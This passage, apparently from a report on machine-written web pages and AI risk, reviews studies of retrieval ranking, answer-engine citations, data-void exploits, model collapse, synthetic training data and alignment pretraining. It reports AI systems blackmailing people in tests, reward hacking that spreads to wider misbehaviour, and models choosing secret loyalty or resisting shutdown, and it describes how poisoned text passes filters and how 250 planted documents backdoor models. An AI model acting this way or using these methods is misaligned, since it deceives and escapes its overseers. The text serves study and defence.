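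Yu and colleagues added these pages to the pool one by one. After each addition, a ranking system picked the ten best pages and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared that answer with the known one. They ran this test twice, once with BM25 as the ranking system and once with GPT-5-nano.

| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
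|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

When half the pages in the pool were machine-written, their share of the top ten was 18 to 26 percentage points higher than random selection would have produced. By the last round, only about two of the ten original pages were still in the top ten. Machine-written pages received 82% to 87% of the citations in the AI answers, slightly more than their share of the top ten.

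The instructions to reuse distinctive words probably affected the result more than any bias the model had towards its own style. Such a bias is possible, since the same small model wrote the pages, ranked them and answered the questions. But it can't be the main explanation, because BM25, which is affected by style only through word choice, gave nearly the same result. A content farm would give similar instructions, so the experiment is realistic for pages aimed at search engines but less so for the machine-written web as a whole.

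Accuracy held up partly because the new pages were correct more often than the originals (66.8% compared with 51.7%, as judged by the larger model). A page that combines several sources can include an answer that only one of them contains. A content farm that summarises the top results may therefore help someone looking for a short factual answer.

The answering model may also have known many of the answers already. Yu and colleagues don't report how often it was right without any pages, so its steady accuracy of 68% to 70% is weak evidence about the quality of the pages it read.

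In another run, the researchers added pages meant to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote an eye-catching draft without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. This didn't always work, since the larger model judged 38.4% of the pages correct.

When two-thirds of the pages in the pool were misleading, they made up less than 0.1% of the language-model ranker's top ten and 19% of BM25's. When they were half the pool, they made up 24% of BM25's top ten. The answering model cited almost none of the misleading pages. The share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 67.9% with the language-model ranker. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move such figures by a point or two.

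This result is less reassuring than it looks. BM25 doesn't check whether a page is true, yet it also kept most of the misleading pages out of the top ten, where a random choice would have made them 67% of the results. They probably scored badly because the model wrote them without seeing the original pages and so left out many of the words that help a page rank. A copy of a good page with one date changed would be much harder to filter out. The language-model ranker may also have detected wrong answers because its training data contained the right ones, which would not help with an AI accident that happened after its training.

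### What a correct answer can hide

Suppose three sources are each wrong one time in five, and a reader believes whatever at least two of them say. If the sources are independent, the reader is wrong about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). If two of them are rewrites of the third, the reader is wrong 20% of the time, the same as with a single source.

The pages that combined the originals in Yu and colleagues' experiment were all rewrites in this sense. Everything in them came from the ten originals, apart from the model's errors and anything it added from memory. A top ten that includes eight such pages looks like ten sources but may depend on two or three. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this difference because the experiment used questions whose answers stayed the same.

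Many answers about AI change quickly. By March 2026, a hundred rewrites of a January article on METR's time horizons would all have been out of date, even though they agreed with one another. METR can update its own page, but nobody is likely to update the rewrites.

A test of this kind would also miss answers that drop a source's uncertainty. For example, a chatbot might say that Claude blackmailed people in tests because Claude had learned to do so from science fiction. A judge comparing that answer with Anthropic's explanation could well mark it as correct, although it leaves out the researchers' doubt and the gap in safety training.

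Many questions about AI risk have no agreed answer. Someone who wants to know whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates needs to find out that economists disagree, and why. If most of the top results rewrite one economist's forecast, the reader misses the disagreement, and there is no answer key to reveal the problem. The quality of results for such questions depends in large part on the range of sources, so the narrowing that Yu and colleagues found could do more harm to these questions than it did to their factual ones.

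### What AI answer engines cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked how often AI answer engines rely on machine-written pages. They put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the same web interfaces that ordinary users see. The questions came from real users of AI tools, with 280 on the environment, 257 on health and 175 on politics.

The engines cited 26,266 different sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, which classed about 16% as machine-written. The engines differed widely:

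| Answer engine | Sources cited per question | Machine-written share | Machine-written sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% | 1.1 |

ChatGPT had the lowest share of machine-written sources, but it cited about twice as many sources overall as the others, so it cited roughly as many machine-written ones as Gemini did. A reader who opens only the first two or three links might prefer ChatGPT for its lower share, but the audit doesn't show where in the list the machine-written sources appeared.

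The share of machine-written sources varied less by topic than by engine. It was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. Allaham and Diakopoulos write that the environment had the highest share, but health is highest in their figures. The shares by topic and by engine are somewhat underestimated, because the totals include sources whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

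The overall figure is probably too low as well. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written, it missed 31%. If it missed the same proportion of machine-written pages among those cited, and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 23%.

Nearly all the machine-written sources came from little-known sites. The 25 most cited sites, which included Wikipedia, US government agencies and scientific publishers, accounted for 24% of the citations but only 3% of the machine-written sources. Most of the other sites appeared once or twice. Pangram flagged all 62 pages cited from one environmental site and all 28 from a self-described "AI-powered research tool".

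The audit recorded what the engines cite but didn't test whether their answers were wrong. It also can't show that the engines cite machine-written pages disproportionately often, because its 16% falls between the two estimates for existing English pages described earlier, Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33%. If the higher estimate is right, the engines cite fewer machine-written pages than they would by choosing at random.

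The engines very likely cite some machine-written pages on AI risk, since all four cited them on all three topics in the audit. The share is harder to guess. A broad question, such as how AI could help someone make a biological weapon, has well-known sources that are free to read, and the engines relied heavily on such sources in the audit. A question about a minor incident at one company might lead mostly to obscure sites. Researchers could settle this by asking the same engines a few hundred questions about AI risk and comparing each answer with the original documents, which would also show whether the machine-written sources had caused any errors.

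### Lost clicks and blocked crawlers

Search results can also get worse because good pages disappear. An AI-written answer gives readers less reason to visit the pages it draws on, and a publisher that depends on those visits may produce less. Chapekis and Lieb, in a 2025 study cited by Allaham and Diakopoulos, found that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. The size of the effect is hard to measure from such comparisons, because summaries may appear more often for questions that a sentence or two can answer, and people would click less on those anyway.

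Lost clicks do the most damage to pages that cost the most to make. The $100 article from the earlier example needs 20,000 views to break even. If one searcher in ten clicks on it, it has to appear in 200,000 searches. If a summary cuts that to one in twenty, the article has to appear in 400,000. Few articles about AI safety attract so much interest, so its publisher is likely to give up. With the same drop in clicks, the machine-written page that cost 1.5 cents needs 60 searches instead of 30, so its publisher is likely to continue.

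METR, Anthropic and the experts behind the international report don't depend on advertising, so they could keep publishing if clicks fell. Journalism is more exposed, because someone has to pay a reporter to spend a week asking outside researchers whether a company's explanation holds up. Coverage of the blackmail tests already had little reporting of that kind.

Publishers can respond by shutting AI companies out. A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors it doesn't want and the pages they should leave alone, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, as rated by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the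 misinformation sites. These shares had risen from 23% and about 5% respectively in September 2023.

Some crawlers collect training data, and others fetch pages for a chatbot that is answering a question. ChatGPT-User is the second kind. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites barred it, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. Suppose eight reputable pages and two unreliable ones discuss an AI incident. If ChatGPT obeyed every site's robots.txt file, it could read on average about 4.4 of the reputable pages and 1.9 of the unreliable ones. The blocking alone would raise the unreliable share of the pages it could read from 20% to about 30%.

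That calculation assumes that the files work as intended, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check. They did test for a stricter method, in which a site's server refuses to send the page to a visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites was much smaller for this method. About 25% of the reputable sites and 26% of the misinformation sites turned away ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers. Another Anthropic crawler was turned away by 18% of the reputable sites and 10% of the misinformation sites. Some misinformation sites are therefore less open to AI crawlers than their files indicate.

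In the Northwestern audit, few of the 25 sites that answer engines cited most were news sites. Blocking may be part of the reason, but a government agency or an encyclopedia would often answer the audit's questions better. On AI risk, blocking would matter most for recent events, where newspapers are often the only independent source.

### Writing pages for chatbots

Answer-engine optimisation, a newer counterpart to search optimisation, means shaping pages so that AI answer engines will cite them. A company might publish a list of the ten best products in its category and put its own first, hoping that a chatbot will repeat the ranking. Like search optimisation, the practice can also help accurate pages. For example, a safety institute that puts a clear summary at the top of a long report makes the report easier for both readers and chatbots to use.

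Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested whether misleading web pages could get into AI answers. They published one page on each of 56 data voids, topics on which the web has little or no reliable information, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and those answers nearly always repeated its content and linked to it. The figure was 42% for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines.

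Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the planted content included a warning about it. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference, and the researchers found no large differences between the three chatbots.

These percentages apply to people who ask about the exact term on the planted page. Guerra and colleagues assumed that something, such as a forum post, had prompted the question. Someone who asks a general question about food supplements would probably never see a page about one invented supplement. The experiment therefore shows how easily a single page can supply an answer when it has no competition, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

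The number of bad pages may matter less than the lack of good ones. Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and others, which concluded that chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites because of gaps in reliable information, not because propagandists are flooding the web.

Thousands of serious pages cover the dangers of AI in general, so the subject as a whole is not a data void. But new voids open whenever a company releases a model or an accident makes the news, because people start searching before anyone has had time to investigate. A publisher that can put up a page within minutes may have almost no competition for a few hours. Invented terms also create voids. One example is "self-behavioral drift", a phrase that The Jerusalem Post wrongly credited to Anthropic. Anyone who asks a chatbot what Anthropic meant by it may get an answer built from pages that repeat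 the mistake, because accurate sources have no reason to use the phrase.

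## What do machine-written pages do to future AI models?

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where about a quarter of pages now contain machine-written or machine-edited text. Training on that text could make future models less capable. Text about AI could also change how models behave, as Anthropic suggested when it linked Claude's blackmail to science fiction. The evidence on capability comes from machine-written text in general. Studies of behaviour have used text about AI risk, but researchers produced it for their experiments rather than taking it from ad-funded sites.

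### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known in 2024 with a paper in *Nature*. Rare material disappears first because each model seldom produces it, so the next model has even less of it to learn from.

A bell curve shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose adults' heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so about two-thirds of adults are within 10 cm of the average. A statistician measures 100 people and fits a bell curve to their heights. The statistician then throws the measurements away, draws 100 made-up heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats this for 100 generations.

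On average, each new curve is slightly too narrow. Its width depends on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The statistician has to use the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sampled heights, by this measure, as the true mean is. With 100 heights, the expected variance is therefore 99% of what it should be. The next generation loses another 1%, and after 100 generations the expected variance, as a share of the original, is:

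0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 100 generations, the standard deviation has fallen from 10 cm to about 6 cm. If the average stayed at 170 cm, the share of people taller than two metres would fall from one in 740 to about one in 2.8 million. In practice the average also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off and the errors accumulate. A total error of 8 cm in either direction would be normal by this point.

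Most runs keep less than 37% of the original variance. A few lucky runs raise the average, while a typical run ends with about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias, but a typical run would still lose almost two-thirds of its variance. This is because random errors multiply from one generation to the next, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the starting value.

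The loss shrinks as the sample grows. With a million heights per generation, it would be 0.0001% each time, too little to notice. Language models learn from far more text than that, so chance is a small part of their problem. They also make systematic errors that a larger sample doesn't correct, such as producing too little rare material.

Developers rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data or computing power. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) presents a theory that training on machine-written data can stop that improvement, weaken it with each generation of models, or make models lose skills. Experiments on an arithmetic task and with the language model Llama 2 supported the theory.

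### What changes when developers keep the old text

The statistician in the example threw away the real measurements. Many researchers have since replied that developers don't have to discard their original data, and that models don't collapse if machine-written text is added to that data instead of replacing it.

Suppose the statistician keeps the 100 real heights, adds 100 made-up ones in each generation, and fits every curve to the whole collection. The first fit loses 1% of the variance, as before. The second uses 200 heights and loses 0.25%, the third loses 0.11%, and fit number t loses 1% ÷ t². These losses shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds about 1.6%. By the hundredth fit, 99% of the heights are made up, yet the curve still has about 98% of its original variance.

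The web is somewhere between the two cases. Old pages often stay online beside new ones, and archives such as Common Crawl keep copies of pages that are no longer online. But owners also replace old text, and some older sites have switched to machine-written pages. Some good sources have also shut out AI developers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. A developer with an older copy still has those sites' earlier pages, but not their newer ones.

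A developer who keeps the old text should therefore be able to avoid outright collapse. Whether the new machine-written pages improve a model or waste part of its training is a separate question.

### Text made for training

Developers now produce machine-written text on purpose, because good human text is running short. In one common method, a language model rewrites a web page as, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and the developer trains another model on the result.

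Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models to compare ordinary web text, rephrased text, machine-written textbooks and mixtures of these. They found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Any advantage from rephrasing therefore has to come from combining rephrased text with human text.

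Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, looked for the best training mix of educational web pages and rewrites of those pages by a small language model, varying the share of rewrites from none to all. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose with the computing power spent on training, from under 10% for the smallest runs to 32% for runs with about 3,300 times as much.

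They scored each model in bits per byte, which measures how poorly it predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. On average across 16 sources of text, a model trained without rewrites scored 1.061, one trained with 32% rewrites scored 0.983, and the model that produced the rewrites scored 0.972. The model trained with 32% rewrites scored better than the one that produced them on ten of the 16 sources, after training with about a tenth of the computing power.

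The best share also depended on the subject. In mathematics, a large model trained only on rewrites scored 0.80, compared with 1.33 for one trained only on the original pages. The rewriting model had learned from better mathematical text than those pages contained, and some of what it learned seems to have reached the new model through the rewrites.

Rewriting helped even without an outside source of knowledge. In another test, Roberts and colleagues trained a model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, then had it rewrite the same pages. A new model of the same size, trained on the pages and the rewrites, did better than any they trained on the pages alone. This held at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model). These tests used a single round of rewriting, so they don't show what would happen after ten rounds.

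Content farms also turn human-written pages into tutorials and lists of questions, so text made for training and text made for ad revenue can look alike. But a developer chooses good pages, controls the share of rewrites and checks whether the model improves. A content farm has little reason to do any of this, and may rewrite a page that was already a rewrite. To reduce the amount of machine-written text in their human-written pages, Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023.

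That precaution would leave out much of what is known about AI risk. METR's time horizons and Anthropic's blackmail tests both date from after 2022, so training data limited to older pages would cover neither. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about recent AI incidents has to use pages from the period when machine-written text was spreading.

### Do filters remove text made for ad revenue?

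Developers filter web pages before training models on them. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical process in which software extracts a page's main text, identifies the language, applies rules meant to detect poor quality and removes near-duplicates. Some developers add a classifier trained to recognise good pages.

Zhang and colleagues tested public versions of this process on deliberately bad text. Some opponents of AI run services that feed such text to AI crawlers. One such service, Poison Fountain, supplies computer code and other text with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or faulty logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

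They also tested tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. At first only 16.4% of the tarpit pages passed the filters. When the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, 91.9% did. They concluded that the filters check the form of a text but not whether it is correct.

Some of this text has reached real collections. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public collection of training text. Those numbers are tiny, and the leading companies may have stricter private filters. The study didn't cover ad-funded pages. But a page written to attract search visitors is usually fluent, well punctuated and divided into full paragraphs, so it should pass a filter that checks form more easily than a tarpit page.

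Removing duplicates has limits too. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that filtered collections still contain near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages that repeat one another's meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan (2026) and eight co-authors derived formulas for how far a model's results depart from the expected improvement when its training text has too little variety of meaning. A hundred rewordings of one article on METR's time horizons could therefore take up space in the training data while adding almost nothing.

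Developers could also filter by authorship. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading language models to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate overall and cost $27 per thousand texts. At that price, checking the roughly 1.6 billion suitable pages in one Common Crawl snapshot would cost about $43 million. A developer could spend much less by using the model to label a sample and training a small detector on the labels.

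But filtering out machine-written pages would do little to improve accuracy, because a detector can't show whether a page is true. The rewriting experiments also suggest that removing all machine-written text could make a model worse.

### Could a few hundred pages matter?

One page is a tiny part of the training data, but small amounts of text can leave traces. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments published after its training data ended, with no web access or list of candidates. It named the correct account for 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. The models had evidently retained much information about how particular people write.

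Training can change what a model believes as well as which styles it recognises. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites experiments by Slocum, Wang and their colleagues in which training on made-up documents gave models new beliefs. It also cites a finding by Mayne and colleagues that models can learn such material imperfectly when the documents contain negations. This could be a problem for pages that correct false claims. For example, a model trained on a page explaining that an AI did not copy itself out of a laboratory might not reliably learn the "not".

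Zhang and colleagues cite research on deliberate attacks in which 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. An attacker designs those documents around a phrase that appears nowhere else. Ordinary web pages about an AI accident compete with other accounts of it, so 250 mistaken articles would probably have less effect, unless hardly anyone else covered the incident.

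Writing habits can also pass from one model to another. Desai and colleagues asked several models to name the company behind machine-written texts. The three best attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by an earlier version, Kimi K2.5. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, which would explain the change. If it did, Moonshot used far more concentrated material than a developer would pick up from the web by accident.

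### Training models on text about AI

Researchers have also tested whether a model can learn misaligned behaviour from text about AI. An AI system's behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what its developers or users intend, for example when the system deceives them or resists shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on datasets that differed only in their content about AI. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests lacked this kind of controlled experiment.

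Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Training began with 500 billion tokens of general web text. A second stage, called midtraining, used 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality texts.

For one model, the researchers removed text about AI and negative descriptions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. Their filter, a list of terms, flagged 9.3% of the general web text. For other models, they left the web text unfiltered and added documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the training data. Language models had written almost 15 million of these documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. About half showed an AI behaving badly in a difficult situation, and the rest showed one behaving well.

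The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it adopt the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 were held out, meaning the researchers produced no documents for them.

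The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after the further training that turns it into a chatbot.

| Training text | Covered situations, before | Held-out situations, before | Covered situations, after | Held-out situations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
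| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Before the further training, removing text about AI lowered the misaligned share from 45% to 31%, and adding good examples throughout lowered it to 9%. Results on the held-out questions were similar, so the model had not simply memorised an answer for each situation. Bad examples had much less effect when the researchers spread them throughout training, raising the share from 45% to 51% on covered situations and making no difference on held-out ones.

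Bad examples had a much larger effect when they came late in training. The models in the "very end" rows had an extra training stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from the added documents. When those documents were bad examples, the misaligned share rose to 74% on covered situations and 68% on held-out ones. This is the clearest evidence in the study that text about misbehaving AI can teach a model to choose misbehaviour.

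### The result that cuts against the thesis

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same further training, using about 2.15 million example conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the model with good examples throughout still chose the misaligned action much less often than the ordinary model, 13% of the time compared with 35%. But the model with bad examples throughout also chose it less often than the ordinary model, only 27% of the time. The gap between these last two grew when the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, with the bad-example model at 21% and the ordinary model at 34%.

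Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. They cite research that found something similar with toxic text. The benefit disappeared in models that saw the bad examples late, which ended at 45% and 46%, worse than the ordinary model.

Articles about dangerous AI are scattered across the web, so the model given bad examples throughout training is the closest match to a future web with many more such articles. That model ended up choosing misaligned actions less often. The results from adding bad examples late would be a better guide if the final data that developers carefully choose contained a large share of these articles. Developers can inspect that data more easily than the rest.

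### How much the test can show

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The ordinary model's 45% and the 51% for the model given bad examples throughout are both close to that, so these models may have had no settled tendency in either direction. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The ordinary model had the strongest bias towards one position, so some of the improvement from 45% to 31% may reflect steadier answers to multiple-choice questions. The shares of 74% and 1% are too far from 50% for random answers or position bias to explain them.

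The test also measures only which written answer a model picks. These models were too small to work through long tasks or use tools such as email. Claude 4's blackmail tests suggest that a model that picks the right answer may still misbehave when it acts.

The added documents matched the test unusually closely. They described situations like those in the questions, explained which action the AI took, and included little else. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of ordinary stories about well-behaved AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than the tailored documents. The researchers suggest that the stories contain too much plot and scenery, or that models of this size can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. They add that the tailored documents may have worked mainly because they resembled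 the test.

That is a reason for caution about blaming science fiction for Claude's behaviour. However, the stories Tice and colleagues tried were about good AIs, and Anthropic did get results from stories when it used a larger model. It also makes the effect of ad-funded pages hard to predict. A cheerful article on the best AI tools for small businesses contains almost nothing about what an AI should do when someone is about to shut it down.

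Standard training may also provide much of the benefit. OLMo 3, another developer's model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 15% of the time on the covered situations, close to the 13% for the model with good examples throughout. OLMo 3 had more extensive training than the models in the experiment, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that the ordinary model's 35% is a poor guide to what chatbots usually do.

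Training each model cost about $35,000, and the researchers trained only one of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance between training runs. The good examples also slightly lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### What later studies found

Several teams have since tested whether documents about AI can improve a model's behaviour, mostly by adding them in midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* summarises their results, which differ on how long the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from documents about Claude's constitution could persist through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Korbak and colleagues found that such effects tended to disappear when a model was trained to reason step by step. They saw no clear improvement in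 more realistic conversations and tasks.

Other results fall in between. Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure. O'Brien and colleagues found that midtraining could influence what a model learned from later training, though the outcome depended on the training settings and on cues in the situation.

This disagreement affects how far the earlier experiment applies to current products. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning or training in reasoning, both of which leading developers now use heavily. If Korbak and colleagues are right, much of what a model learns from text about AI may be gone before the model is released to the public.

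*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes related evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that models that learned to cheat to get high scores on tasks, which is called reward hacking, went on to misbehave in other ways too. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers also trained models on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being a bad AI. The result supports the idea that a model's behaviour depends partly on what its training text has taught it to expect of AIs.

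The follow-up studies used documents that researchers chose or produced for the purpose. Their results make it more plausible that web pages about AI affect models' behaviour, but none of the studies measured the effect of the pages that people and content farms publish.

### Should people stop writing about AI risk?

Tice and colleagues credit the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" to a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, which warned that text about misaligned AI might be poisoning future models. Taken at face value, that warning and the fall from 45% to 31% might suggest that people should write less about the dangers of AI.

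The experiment's 14-point difference can't show what would happen if only the warnings were removed, because the filter took out almost all discussion of AI, including product news and neutral explanations as well as warnings and frightening fiction. Most of the difference also disappeared after further training, when the model trained on filtered text chose the misaligned action 31% of the time and the ordinary model 35%.

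Adding good examples worked better than removing text, and it didn't require anyone to stay silent. Doing both added little benefit. After further training, the misaligned share was 13% with good examples alone and 16% when the researchers also removed web text about AI. When they told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the shares were 9% and 7%, respectively.

The good examples depended on writing about AI risk. The researchers based the test situations on books, articles and podcasts about AI safety, and many of the documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. An example of an AI refusing to deceive its developers would have been harder to write if people had not already thought about how an AI might do so.

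Tice and colleagues see a case for removing some material, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model work out when someone is watching. Developers can leave such pages out of the training data, and people can still read them. If careful writers stopped publishing them instead, readers would lose the explanations, and a larger share of the training text about AI would come from novels, films and content farms.

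## Has public understanding of AI risk got worse?

Nobody can show directly that public understanding has got worse, because no long-running survey appears to have asked the public the same factual questions about AI risk before and after machine-written pages spread. Pollsters have tracked worry about AI for years and often ask what governments should do about it, but the answers are a poor measure of what people know.

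The surveys below are about AI, and several are about its dangers. The experiments on repetition, recognition and trust were mostly about other topics, so applying their results to AI risk is an inference.

### Concern rose early and then levelled off

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. The table also includes the earlier results from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

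| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in Americans' concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming famous. Concern then stayed within two points for three years, while the share of web pages with machine-written or machine-edited text climbed to about 24%. If those pages were making Americans steadily more afraid, concern should have kept rising. But some pages frighten readers and others reassure them, so their effects could have cancelled out.

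*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys that recruited people at random instead of letting them sign up. Many people chose a middle answer when they could, so the wording made a difference, but in every survey more people were negative about AI than positive. In October 2026, for example, 17% of the 2,545 people in an Ipsos survey called AI "extremely bad" for society, and 2% called it "extremely good".

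According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk, which goes slightly beyond what the poll asked. People might be "somewhat concerned" whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in five. When Quinnipiac asked people to compare two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

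Quinnipiac published that poll shortly after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had shown millions of people that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, an episode described in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both report growing concern that month. But the alarm seems to have changed only some answers, since 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to the 55% who did in March.

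Large majorities want more control over AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. People can hold either view without knowing what standards already exist.

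### What people know about AI

People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI have barely changed. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 47% of US adults felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45% in March 2026. Stanford HAI (2026) reports similarly stable ratings in Ipsos surveys across about 30 countries. But people may feel well informed and be wrong, so these ratings don't measure what people know.

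Three American surveys from 2025 tested knowledge of AI. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses an August survey of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,519 adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a survey in which 2,000 adults judged which of 16 things AI could already do.

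| What people had to know | Survey | Share who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots write text and answer questions with it | Mishra | 86% |
| An AI connected to the internet can still make things up | Eom and colleagues | 68% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | Eom and colleagues | 66% |
| What it means for an AI to "hallucinate" | Mishra | 51% |
| A well-written prompt doesn't guarantee a true answer | Eom and colleagues | 51% |
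| AI can already deceive humans | Bryson Gillette | Just under half |
| AI learned to write by reading huge amounts of text | Mishra | 39% |
| Chatbots answer by guessing which words come next | Mishra | 28% |

These figures show how easily a change of question could be mistaken for a change in knowledge. The 51% comes from a question about the meaning of a word, so Mishra goes too far in taking it to mean that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Of those asked, 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Two months later, when Eom and colleagues described the problem in plain language, about two-thirds of people recognised it, although only 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating".

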